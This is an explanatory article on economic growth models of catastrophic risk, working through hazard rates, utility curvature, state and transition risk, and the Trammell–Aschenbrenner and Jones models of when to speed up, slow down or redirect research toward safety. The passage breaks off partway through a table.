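# Directed research and the timing of safety work in growth models of catastrophic risk

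## What does a growth model of catastrophic risk contain?

Growth models of catastrophic risk are mathematical models, mostly from economics, that link technological progress to the chance that a civilisation destroys itself. They add a probability of disaster to the standard theory of economic growth, in which people grow richer because researchers keep adding to a stock of ideas. The disaster is human extinction or another equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, and the models include nothing after it.

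The literature is small. In *Life and Growth*, a 2013 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016, the Stanford economist Charles Jones added life-saving inventions to a standard growth model. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied Jones's framework to the survival of civilisation in a 2020 draft. In both models, researchers choose between inventions that raise consumption and inventions that reduce danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a simpler model without that choice, and mainly argues that faster growth often lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. The models differ in many ways but share most of their components.

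### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calibrate their worked example to give a current hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, matching a much-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. This rate is illustrative, and nobody has measured it. Natural disasters would add very little to it. They cite an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species last, that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. The models therefore focus on human-made dangers.

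Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives cumulative risk, X. The probability of surviving for ever is then

S = e^(−X),

and the same formula works for a shorter stretch if X covers only those years. The exponential appears because chances of survival multiply. A civilisation that gets through each year with probability 0.999 gets through a hundred years with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is 0.905. By the formula, a century at 0.1% makes X equal to 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is also 0.905, so the chance of catastrophe within the century is about 9.5%. After a thousand years X has reached 1 and the chance of survival is down to 37%. After ten thousand years it is about 1 in 22,000. Any constant hazard rate, however low, makes catastrophe certain in the limit.

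If the hazard rate instead starts at the same 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the first 50 years add about 0.036 to X, the next 50 add 0.018, the next 50 add 0.009, and the total never passes 0.072. Since e^(−0.072) is 0.93, this civilisation has about a 93% chance of surviving for ever, even though its hazard rate never reaches zero.

A falling hazard rate is not enough by itself to give a civilisation a chance of permanent survival. Suppose that the rate halves in the first 50 years and that each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. If the decline is smooth, each of these periods adds the same amount to X, roughly 0.035, so the sum grows without limit. The civilisation has an 86% chance of lasting a thousand years but no chance of lasting for ever. The hazard rate in this example eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner,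 among hazard rates that fall as a power of time, only those that fall faster than 1/t leave any chance of permanent survival.

A high hazard rate is not necessarily worse than a low one if it lasts for less time. Ten years at 1% add as much to cumulative risk as a hundred years at 0.1%. Much of the argument about fast and slow growth depends on this tradeoff between how dangerous a period is and how long it lasts.

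### The planner and the discount rate

Somebody in the model has to decide how much danger to accept. Economists give the job to a planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources so as to maximise expected discounted welfare:

∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(C(t)) dt.

Here C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility people get from it, and S(t) is the probability that civilisation has survived until then. The discount rate, ρ, sets how quickly the planner's concern for welfare falls with distance in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 2% a year in their example. At that rate, welfare 35 years from now counts half as much as welfare today, welfare a century away about 14% as much, and welfare five centuries away hardly at all.

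The planner in these models usually has no special concern for the distant future, and the path that maximises discounted welfare is not the safest one available. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the two paths never quite coincide. Results about what the planner would choose therefore differ from results about what gives civilisation the best odds of survival, and the literature contains both. The planner is also a benchmark, and real governments may spend far less on safety than it would, which would weaken conclusions that assume good policy.

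### Curvature and the wealth effect on safety

How much danger the planner accepts depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. Nearly all of these models use the same family:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with the logarithm of c in place of the second term when γ equals 1. The parameter γ is the curvature of utility. It fixes how fast an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people grow richer: marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit, is c^(−γ). The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. Economists normally give death a utility of zero, and when γ is above 1 the second term is negative, so without a positive constant people in the model would prefer to be dead.

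*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) bases its choice of ū on what Americans give up to avoid small risks of death. Those choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times yearly consumption of roughly $40,000. If consumption today is set to 1 and γ is 2, ū must be 7 to match that factor of six, and utility becomes 7 − 1/c.

Now double consumption. Marginal utility, 1/c², falls from 1 to a quarter. Total utility rises only from 6 to 6.5. To express the value of a life-year in multiples of yearly consumption, divide utility by marginal utility times consumption. Before the doubling that gives 6, and after it 6.5 divided by (0.25 × 2), which is 13. Each multiple now refers to a yearly consumption of $80,000, so in money a year of life has gone from $240,000 to just over $1 million. People have become twice as rich, and they value a year of life more than four times as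 highly. The same calculation for other curvatures, again starting from a factor of six, gives:

| Curvature γ | Marginal utility after consumption doubles | Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Value of a life-year, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one half | 6 → 6.7 | 240,000 → 535,000 |
| 2 | one quarter | 6 → 13 | 240,000 → 1.04 million |
| 3 | one eighth | 6 → 25.5 | 240,000 → 2.04 million |

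This is the wealth effect on safety, the tendency of a richer society to give up more consumption for survival. With γ at 2, people who would have paid about 6% of a year's consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing that year of life will pay about 13% after the doubling. With γ at 1, the share rises only from 6% to 6.7%. The effect can disappear when γ is well below 1. Jones shows that if γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the value of a life-year relative to consumption stays the same however rich people become.

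With γ at 2, utility can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption, and people today already have 6. On these figures, a planner should refuse to trade today's world for one of limitless wealth if the trade carried more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ at 1, utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth could justify almost any risk of extinction.

Jones shows how much the result depends on γ with a stylised technology, which he takes to be advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he says he made up. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as 1% of the value of a life-year is less than 10% of consumption, which holds until a life-year is worth ten years of consumption. With γ at 2, that point comes once consumption has grown by 57%, after about four and a half years of use and a cumulative 4% chance of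 extinction. With γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of the curvature from macroeconomics and describe values up to 2 as standard. Health care offers some indirect evidence for the wealth effect. In a research summary, also titled *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) points out that health spending in the United States rose from about 5% of national income in 1960 to more than 17%, and that the share is rising in every rich OECD country with data over the period. This fits the theory, since a person who already has several televisions gains more from extra days of life than from another screen. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit, whereas protection against the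 end of civilisation benefits everyone, whoever pays for it.

### Where ideas come from

Growth theory treats technology as a stock of ideas. An idea differs from a machine or a loaf of bread in that any number of people can use it at once, and it does not wear out. Jones writes the production of new ideas in a form that goes back to Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 and his own of 1995:

new ideas per year = R^λ · A^φ,

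where R is the number of researchers and A is the existing stock. Economists call this an idea production function. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. At λ equal to 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. At lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ captures the effect of past discoveries on new ones. If it is positive, old ideas help researchers to find new ones, and if it is negative the easy ideas went first and the remaining ones are harder to reach.

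Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so steady growth in ideas requires a growing number of researchers. If λ is 1 and φ is one half, for example, quadrupling the stock of ideas only doubles the number of new ideas that the same researchers produce each year, so the growth rate halves. In this case, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year supports 2% annual growth in ideas. Researchers are scarce, and putting them on one problem means giving up work they could have done on another.

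A model can include more than one stock of ideas. Consumption technology, A, raises the output of ordinary goods. Safety technology, B, lowers the hazard rate or makes it cheaper to lower. Jones gives B the same production function as A, with its own researchers and its own past discoveries to build on, so any difference between the two sectors comes from what people want rather than from an assumption that one kind of idea is easier to find.

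### Protection today and knowledge that lasts

A society can buy safety by spending on protection now or by paying for safety research, which adds to B. Protection includes inspectors, disease surveillance, safer but costlier ways of producing things, and bans on profitable but dangerous ones. The models differ in which of the two they include.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works only with the first. People face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and money spent during the period lowers it. A rough version of his formula multiplies three numbers. The value of an average American's remaining life is about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. The risk is 1%, and a 1% increase in spending lowers it by 0.01% of itself, an effectiveness of 0.01. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, suggests spending about 1.8%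 of national income on protection, without counting future generations at all. The effectiveness figure is the weakest of the three, because nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. A more basic limit for questions of timing is that the model contains no stock of knowledge, so nobody in it can learn something early and use it later.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat safety as a running cost. Each year, their planner decides what fraction of possible consumption to keep and gives up the rest for a lower hazard rate. In their example, giving up 10% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 19%. If the planner stops making this sacrifice, the hazard rate immediately returns to its earlier level.

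In Jones's two-sector model, workers make safety goods and scientists make safety ideas, and protection depends on both. His examples of safety goods include airbags, pollution scrubbers in coal plants and lifeguards at swimming pools. A better airbag design is lasting knowledge that makes every later airbag more protective for the same labour, but it saves no one until a factory builds it. Research and spending complement each other in this model, and even an enormous stock of safety ideas provides no protection without workers to make safety goods. The case for research in advance of a danger depends on someone paying to use the results when the danger comes.

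### State risk and transition risk

The models also need to specify what makes technology dangerous. State risk accrues for every year that civilisation spends at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are the obvious example, since each year they exist brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner connect it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy whoever draws it.

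The simplest model of transition risk is what Jones calls Russian roulette. In each generation a decision-maker either does research or stops. Research almost always raises consumption, but with a small probability it kills. Stopping carries no danger. Under state risk, by contrast, stopping leaves the accumulated danger in place permanently, and a constant hazard rate makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which cannot be right if any risky technology already exists.

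The two kinds of risk also depend on time differently. In a state with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 4.9% over 50 years and about half that over 25. Ten experiments that each carry a 0.5% chance of disaster also carry a combined risk of about 4.9%, whether scientists run them in one year or over a century, provided that the danger of each stays the same. Many real technologies carry both kinds of risk. An engineered pathogen could escape during the first experiment, and once the method is widely known, somebody could misuse it in any year.

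### The direction of research

In a one-dimensional model, a single number, A, describes the whole state of technology. As A rises, civilisation passes through every level in a fixed order, and policy can change only the speed. The ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to make vaccines against them arrive at the same level of A. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results for this case apply only to a perfectly balanced acceleration, which speeds up everything relevant to the hazard rate by the same amount. They add that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging the tools of pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

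To study that possibility, a model needs directed technical change, which means that someone in the model determines the direction of technological progress by allocating researchers among kinds of invention. Jones takes the idea from 2002 work by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Jones's planner decides how many people do research, how many of those researchers work on safety ideas, and how many of the remaining workers make safety goods. The wealth effect then acts on research as well as on spending, because a society that values survival more has more reason to invent ways of surviving.

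Something like this may have happened in medicine. Jones reports that health-related work rose from around 7% of American research and development in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006, and that medical equipment and drugs rose from 4% of patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. He calls the research figures far from perfect, partly because research is hard to classify by purpose. Still, they suggest the direction of research can shift a long way within a few decades.

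If the direction of research can change, so can the order in which technologies are invented. One civilisation might develop its dangerous technologies first and another its safeguards, yet both might have the same inventions a century from now and face the same hazard rate from then on. They would still have faced different levels of danger in the intervening years, which count towards cumulative risk. A model with only one kind of technology cannot represent the difference between these two histories.

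## What follows if technology has only one dimension?

If a single number describes all of technology, research policy can change only how fast that number rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how that speed affects the chance of survival. In their December 2024 version, which contains the full model and a simulation, faster progress either raises that chance or leaves it unchanged, as long as danger comes from the level of technology a civilisation has reached. The effect is less clear when danger comes from the act of invention. In their December 2025 revision, they consider both kinds of danger and look for the growth rate that makes catastrophe least likely.

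### Speed without policy

In the simplest case the hazard rate depends on A alone, technology rises without limit, and nobody responds to danger. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt.

Technology never falls back in this model, so it passes through each level exactly once. That makes it possible to add up the same risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology rises, and 1/Ȧ is the time civilisation spends on each unit of progress. The risk from each level of technology is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent at that level. Speed affects only the time spent, so moving faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range and doesn't change the risk from other levels.

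Suppose a civilisation passes through three stages of technology, each lasting 50 years. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.4% in the second, 0.05% in the third and zero after that. The table shows what happens if the timing changes.

| Path | Years in each stage | Cumulative risk | Chance of permanent survival | Chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
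| Original path | 50, 50, 50 | 0.275 | 76% | 4.9% |
| First stage twice as fast | 25, 50, 50 | 0.25 | 78% | 11.8% |
| All stages twice as fast | 25, 25, 25 | 0.1375 | 87% | 11.8% |
| Second stage starts early but ends on its old date | 25, 75, 50 | 0.35 | 70% | 11.8% |
| Progress stops in the second stage | 50, then for ever | infinite | 0 | 4.9% |

On the second path, people reach the dangerous stage 25 years early. Their chance of dying in a catastrophe within 50 years more than doubles, so the acceleration looks reckless to anyone alive at the time. It still improves the odds of permanent survival, because civilisation has to go through the dangerous stage at some point and has now spent less time getting there. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that concern for the short term, but not the long term, can be a reason to slow technology down.

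On the fourth path, by contrast, civilisation enters the dangerous stage early and leaves it no sooner, so it spends 25 more years there and its chance of survival drops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not count this as an acceleration, because slower progress later cancels the early gain. A subsidy might bring one dangerous invention forward by a decade without bringing forward anything that comes after it. The theorem does not apply to such a subsidy, because it covers only changes that also make civilisation leave the dangerous levels earlier.

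If the hazard rate never falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, catastrophe is certain on any timetable. Speeding through a limited range of technology then removes only a finite amount from an infinite total, so the chance of survival stays at zero. The result is therefore that acceleration cannot raise cumulative risk, not that it always lowers it.

A permanent acceleration can sometimes save a civilisation that would otherwise face certain catastrophe. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% divided by A. If A counts the years, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent catastrophe. If A grows with the square of the number of years, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t², the cumulative risk from the first year onwards is 0.01, and the chance of permanent survival is 99%. Doubling the speed at every level of A would not have been enough, because the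 cumulative risk was infinite and would still be infinite after being halved.

Stagnation, by contrast, fixes the hazard rate permanently at a positive level, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Going backwards would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of modern biotechnology a second time. If such shocks kept happening, humanity would presumably suffer a catastrophe during one of the repeats.

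The mathematics here is very general because it assumes little about the shape of the hazard curve. It therefore gives no reason to expect technology to become safe eventually, an objection the philosopher David Thorstad has pressed. It also does not cover growth in risky technology alone, where safeguards still arrive when they otherwise would have.

### When the planner starts to pay for safety

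To explain why the hazard rate might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring in the planner. A now stands for the most that society could consume. It grows at a constant rate g, and the planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume:

C = A · x.

The hazard rate depends on both numbers:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of danger. The exponent α is positive, so if the planner spends nothing on safety, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous. This assumption is quite pessimistic, since it means technology never becomes safer by itself. The exponent β is greater than 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns, and the first units spent provide the most protection.

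The model also needs β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β.

If consumption stays the same and all new capacity goes into safety, the hazard rate falls only when β exceeds α. Otherwise, the only way to avoid catastrophe would be to let consumption shrink towards nothing, which would itself destroy civilisation. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety, and halves it if consumption stays the same.

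Suppose that the planner considers giving up 1% of this year's consumption. The cost is 1% of C multiplied by marginal utility, C^(−γ), which comes to 1% of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard rate falls by about β%. The value of that reduction is β% of δ · v, where v is the value of the future, meaning all the discounted welfare that the planner expects if civilisation survives the present moment. A planner who has begun to make sacrifices therefore chooses x so that

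C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v.

At low levels of technology the left side is larger even with no sacrifice at all. People are poor enough to need the consumption, and the hazard rate is low. The planner leaves x at 1, consumption equals A, and the condition for giving up nothing is

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ β · δ̄ · v.

As technology advances, the left side shrinks, and the right side grows because a richer future is worth more. The two sides are equal at only one date, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call t*. From then on, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption.

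Before t*, the hazard rate rises at α times the growth rate of technology. What happens afterwards is easiest to see by rearranging the planner's condition:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β · v).

If γ is greater than 1, the top of this fraction shrinks as consumption grows, while v rises towards a ceiling, so the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall in the hazard rate is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar curve in environmental economics, on which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Consumption keeps growing throughout, but more slowly after t*, because the planner then splits the gains from technology between consumption and safety.

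### Why survival depends on γ

A falling hazard rate allows permanent survival only if it falls fast enough, and this depends on how v behaves in the long run.

When γ is greater than 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does the value of the future, v. Once v is close to its limit, the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. When γ equals 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1 and utility is the logarithm of consumption, so utility and v both rise linearly over time. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. When γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the two cancel and the hazard rate settles at a positive constant.

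Applying the model's long-run formulas to the simulation's other parameter values gives the following results:

| Curvature γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Long-run growth of consumption | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | 1% a year | none |
| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/t | 1% a year | none |
| 1.5 | halves every 173 years | 0.8% a year | positive |
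| 2 | halves every 104 years | 0.67% a year | positive |
| 3 | halves every 69 years | 0.5% a year | positive |

The planner in these calculations cares almost nothing about whether civilisation exists in a thousand years. But people who are rich enough value the next few decades of life far more than extra consumption, and continually protecting the next few decades protects the distant future as a by-product.

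The same dependence on wealth makes slow growth dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a permanent slowdown in which technology grows only as a power of time, t^k. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if k is greater than 5. If k were 4, people would still grow richer without limit, but their willingness to pay for safety would rise too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

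With γ below 1, growth can shorten civilisation's expected life. If γ is 0.5 and technology stops at the simulation's starting level, the hazard rate stays at 0.024% a year and civilisation lasts about 4,200 years on average. With continued growth, the hazard rate eventually settles at 0.5% a year, which leaves about 200 more years on average. Civilisation has no chance of lasting for ever in either case, but someone who cared about the next few thousand years would strongly prefer that technology stop. The authors regard γ above 1 as the better supported case, but the claim that faster growth is safer depends on this parameter and on what counts as safety.

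### The 2024 simulation

The December 2024 version illustrates the curve with these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount rate, ρ | 2% a year |
| Curvature of utility, γ | 1.5 |
| Growth of technology, g | 2% a year |
| Initial technology, A at year 0 | 2 |
| Effect of technology on hazard, α | 1 |
| Effect of consumption choice on hazard, β | 2 |
| Scale of hazard, δ̄ | 0.00012 |

Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is 2024. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take ρ, γ and g from macroeconomic research. They set initial technology so that a year of life in year 75 is worth about four times yearly consumption. The three hazard parameters have much weaker support. The mid-century peak in the hazard rate is an assumption rather than a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose these parameters to produce a rate of about 0.1%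 in year 75 and a peak near year 100, partly to make the curve easy to see on a graph.

In year 75, the planner still gives up nothing, because the loss from a 1% sacrifice would be more than twice the value of the extra safety. The hazard rate keeps rising by 2% a year until about year 100, when it reaches just under 0.18% and begins to fall. The chance of permanent survival from year 75 onwards is about 65%.

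That figure corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The 25 years before the peak contribute only 0.035, and more than nine-tenths of the risk comes later, during the long decline. The 65% therefore depends mainly on what people do centuries from now. By year 400, the planner gives up about 97% of the consumption the economy could provide. People still consume roughly sixteen times as much as in year 75, but assuming such a large sacrifice extrapolates far beyond anything economists have observed about the value of life.

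The early part of the path also looks wrong, because spending on preventing catastrophe starts only in 2049, whereas real societies already spend money on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, about $100 million a year went to work aimed specifically at existential risk. They think the true sacrifice is much larger once one counts profitable activities that regulation prevents and safety work with several purposes. A small change to the hazard formula near x = 1 would let spending begin earlier, while the hazard rate is still rising, and would not change the long-run behaviour.

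### What a ten-year leap is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the simulation to put a size on the benefit of acceleration. Suppose that technology jumps in year 75 to the level it would otherwise have reached in year 85, and then grows at its usual rate. A rises by 22%, and so does the hazard rate, since the planner is not yet making any sacrifices. But civilisation skips ten years of exposure, which would have added

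0.001 · ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

to cumulative risk. The chance of survival rises by about 1.1% of itself, or 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for ten years of progress across all of technology. A measure that lowered the hazard rate by 2.6% at every later date would reduce cumulative risk by the same amount. The simulation has no safety technology to invest in, so it cannot show how hard such a measure would be to find. But it suggests that changing the speed of progress has little effect on risk compared with even a modest lasting improvement in safety. Delay also does little harm. If technology stood still for ten years at its year-75 level and then resumed its old path, the chance of survival would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. If the standstill led to a lasting cut of about 2.6% in the hazard rate, that would roughly offset the loss.

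Longer accelerations have a second benefit in this model. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the prospect of faster growth makes the future more valuable and justifies more protection today. The ten-year leap lacks this benefit because it is instantaneous and happens before the sacrifices begin.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare how greater wealth and greater patience affect policy. Like a richer planner, a planner with a lower discount rate values the future more and gives up more consumption for safety. On the simulation's parameters, though, patience lowers the hazard rate more. Late on the path, doubling technology lowers it by about 13%, because the extra danger of the technology cancels much of the extra caution. Halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43%. All of these effects assume that governments do roughly what the planner would do.

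### Danger from development itself

So far, the danger has come from having technology. To include the danger of developing it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how strongly speed affects danger. If ζ is zero, speed has no direct effect and the model reduces to the earlier one. If the planner does not react, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. Cumulative risk over a given range of levels is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29% when ζ is 0.5, stays the same when ζ is 1, and doubles when ζ is 2.

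A value of 1 describes experiments whose dangers are independent, so running two at once doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years. A value above 1 means experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before the second begins. A value below 1 means simultaneous experiments share some of their danger.

Jones's Russian roulette model is essentially the case in which ζ is 1, α is −1 and the planner cannot buy protection. The hazard rate then becomes δ̄ · Ȧ/A, a fixed multiple of the growth rate. Between technology levels A₀ and A₁, cumulative risk is

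X = δ̄ · ln(A₁/A₀),

and no date or speed appears in the formula. Slower research only postpones the danger, and the one way to reduce it is to stop.

Whether the planner stops again depends on curvature. In Jones's model, optimal policy leaves some chance of permanent survival if γ is 1 or higher, whereas the state-risk model requires γ to be strictly above 1. When γ equals 1, the value of life relative to consumption rises slowly but without limit, so a fixed risk eventually stops being worth taking and the planner stops. Stopping removes all danger at once in Jones's model, but in the state-risk model the danger remains and the planner has to keep reducing it fast enough forever.

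Jones's *A.I. Dilemma* (2024) has the same structure. In its stylised example, a planner with γ = 2 stops using AI after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%. If AI advances twice as fast, with 20% annual growth and a 2% annual risk instead of 10% and 1%, the planner stops at the same level of consumption and the same cumulative risk, but after a little over two years. Both depend on the danger per unit of progress, which doesn't change when growth and annual risk double together.

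Jones does give one reason to accept more danger, which is that AI may also help people live longer. Its benefits would then be of the same kind as the loss from extinction, as *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter essay on both papers, points out. Extra consumption loses most of its value as people grow rich, but extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. This can justify going further with AI before stopping. It doesn't affect how fast to go, because the risk of reaching any given level is still the same at any speed.

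Speed is neutral, however, only if ζ is exactly 1 and a world without further progress is perfectly safe. If existing technology adds even a small state risk, slower progress means more years of exposure to it, with no reduction in transition risk. The economist Gan (2026) applies this reasoning to advanced AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Slowing down adds months of danger from the models already in use and leaves the danger of moving to stronger ones unchanged. A pause removes the danger of moving forward while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous during the pause, and the postponed step still lies ahead when it ends.

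A planner who can buy protection changes the conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner is making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative transition risk whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the simulation's values of β and γ, the limit is 5 instead of 1. Faster development raises the hazard rate, which makes each sacrifice of consumption more worthwhile, so the planner spends more on safety. That spending protects against every experiment under way at the time. Halving the danger of two experiments may require two periods of reduced consumption if they happen one after the other, but only one if they happen together.

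The authors say that their formula exaggerates this benefit. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against accidents at any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The higher limit also applies only after sacrifices begin, in about 2049 in the simulation. Until then, the planner does not respond to a small increase in danger, and the dividing line is still ζ = 1. For the near future, the 2024 model therefore gives little reason to think that policy would offset the risks of faster experimentation.

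### The safest rate of growth

In the abstract of the revision dated 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival, so society has to trade one for the other only above it.

According to a passage from the revision's introduction, reproduced in a business newsletter (2PM's *Strategy*, 2026), the safest growth rate is above zero if there is any state risk. If the hazard rate is also strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that it rises more than proportionally, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite.

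Faster technological progress shortens exposure to state risk but increases transition risk. Suppose a civilisation needs 50 years to cross some range of technology at its present speed, and state risk is 0.1% a year. Transition risk is 0.025% a year at the present speed and rises with the square of the speed, so ζ is 2.

| Speed | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
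| Half | 100 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| Present | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Double | 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Four times | 12.5 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

The safest speed is twice the present one. At four times the present speed, total risk is the same as it is now, and at higher speeds it is greater. Without the state risk, the safest choice would be to stop. If transition risk rose only in proportion to speed, faster would always be safer. Convexity of transition risk does not guarantee a limit to safe acceleration, because the extra danger from speed may level off before it outweighs the benefit of the time saved.

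The present speed could equally be too high. If transition risk began at 0.4% a year in the same example, the safest speed would be half the present one. So a positive optimum rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but it does not show whether growth today is too slow. 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, which is a stronger claim than the quoted passage supports. Whether slower progress is safer depends on how large the two risks are and how sharply transition risk rises with speed, and nobody has good measurements of either.

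In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy attempts a more empirical assessment of one danger, engineered pandemics. He weighs the benefits of science as a whole for income and health against the deaths that new biological capabilities might cause. His risk estimates come from a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave very different answers. The expected returns to science are strongly positive if he leaves out the remote possibility that civilisation ends. If he includes it, whether the returns are positive depends on which group's forecasts one believes and how much weight one gives to the distant future.

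## What changes when researchers can choose between consumption and safety?

In a one-dimensional model, all technology advances together, so society can become safer only by giving up consumption. Jones's two-sector model also lets the planner decide how many scientists look for ideas that raise consumption and how many look for ideas that save lives. Growth creates no danger in this model, so the choice mainly affects how quickly people get richer. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption itself is dangerous, so the choice can determine whether civilisation survives.

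### Two kinds of goods and two kinds of ideas

The economy in Jones's *Life and Growth* produces consumption goods, C, and safety goods, H. Output in each sector depends on the number of workers there and on the ideas they can use:

C = A^α · L_C

H = B^α · L_H

L_C and L_H are the workers in the two sectors, and α measures how much a larger stock of ideas raises output per worker. Scientists add to the two stocks of ideas:

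new consumption ideas per year = a · S_A^λ · A^φ

new safety ideas per year = b · S_B^λ · B^φ

S_A and S_B are the numbers of scientists in the two sectors, a and b are constants, and λ and φ are the usual parameters of an idea production function. Every person is either a worker or a scientist in one of the two sectors.

Safety goods lower the death rate:

δ = h^(−β), where h = H/N.

N is the population, so h is the amount of safety goods per person. The exponent β is the elasticity of mortality with respect to safety goods, so a 1% rise in h lowers the death rate by about β%. (In the one-dimensional model, α and β stood for other things.) Jones has individual deaths in mind, but δ can also stand for the hazard rate of a catastrophe. Under that reading, danger exists from the start and growth never adds to it.

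As a benchmark, suppose that the share of people in each job never changes. Output per person then grows at the same long-run rate in both sectors:

ḡ = m · n, where m = αλ/(1 − φ).

Here n is the growth rate of the population, and m is the growth in output per person that each 1% of population growth eventually produces. Jones cites 0.5 to 2 as a plausible range for m. Both sectors grow equally fast because they have the same α, λ and φ.

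### A race between falling mortality and the rising value of life

Jones's planner divides workers between the sectors by this rule:

(1 − ℓ)/ℓ = β · δ · ṽ.

The share of workers who make consumption goods is ℓ, so the left side is the number of safety workers per consumption worker. The value of a life, measured in years of consumption, is ṽ. Multiplying ṽ by the death rate gives the yearly loss from deaths that safety goods could in principle prevent. How scientists are divided between consumption and safety also depends on this product.

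Economic growth pushes the two parts of this product in opposite directions. Suppose that consumption and safety goods per person both double, and that β is 0.25. The death rate falls by 16%. If γ is 1.5 and people are already rich, the value of a life relative to consumption rises by 41%, so the yearly loss rises by 19% and the planner moves workers and scientists into safety. If γ is 1.1, the value of a life rises by only 7%, so the yearly loss falls by 10% and the planner moves workers and scientists out of safety.

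The two effects balance when γ equals 1 + β. Jones derives three long-run outcomes:

| Curvature of utility | Where workers and scientists end up | Growth of consumption per person | Growth of safety goods per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ above 1 + β | almost all in safety | slower than ḡ | ḡ |
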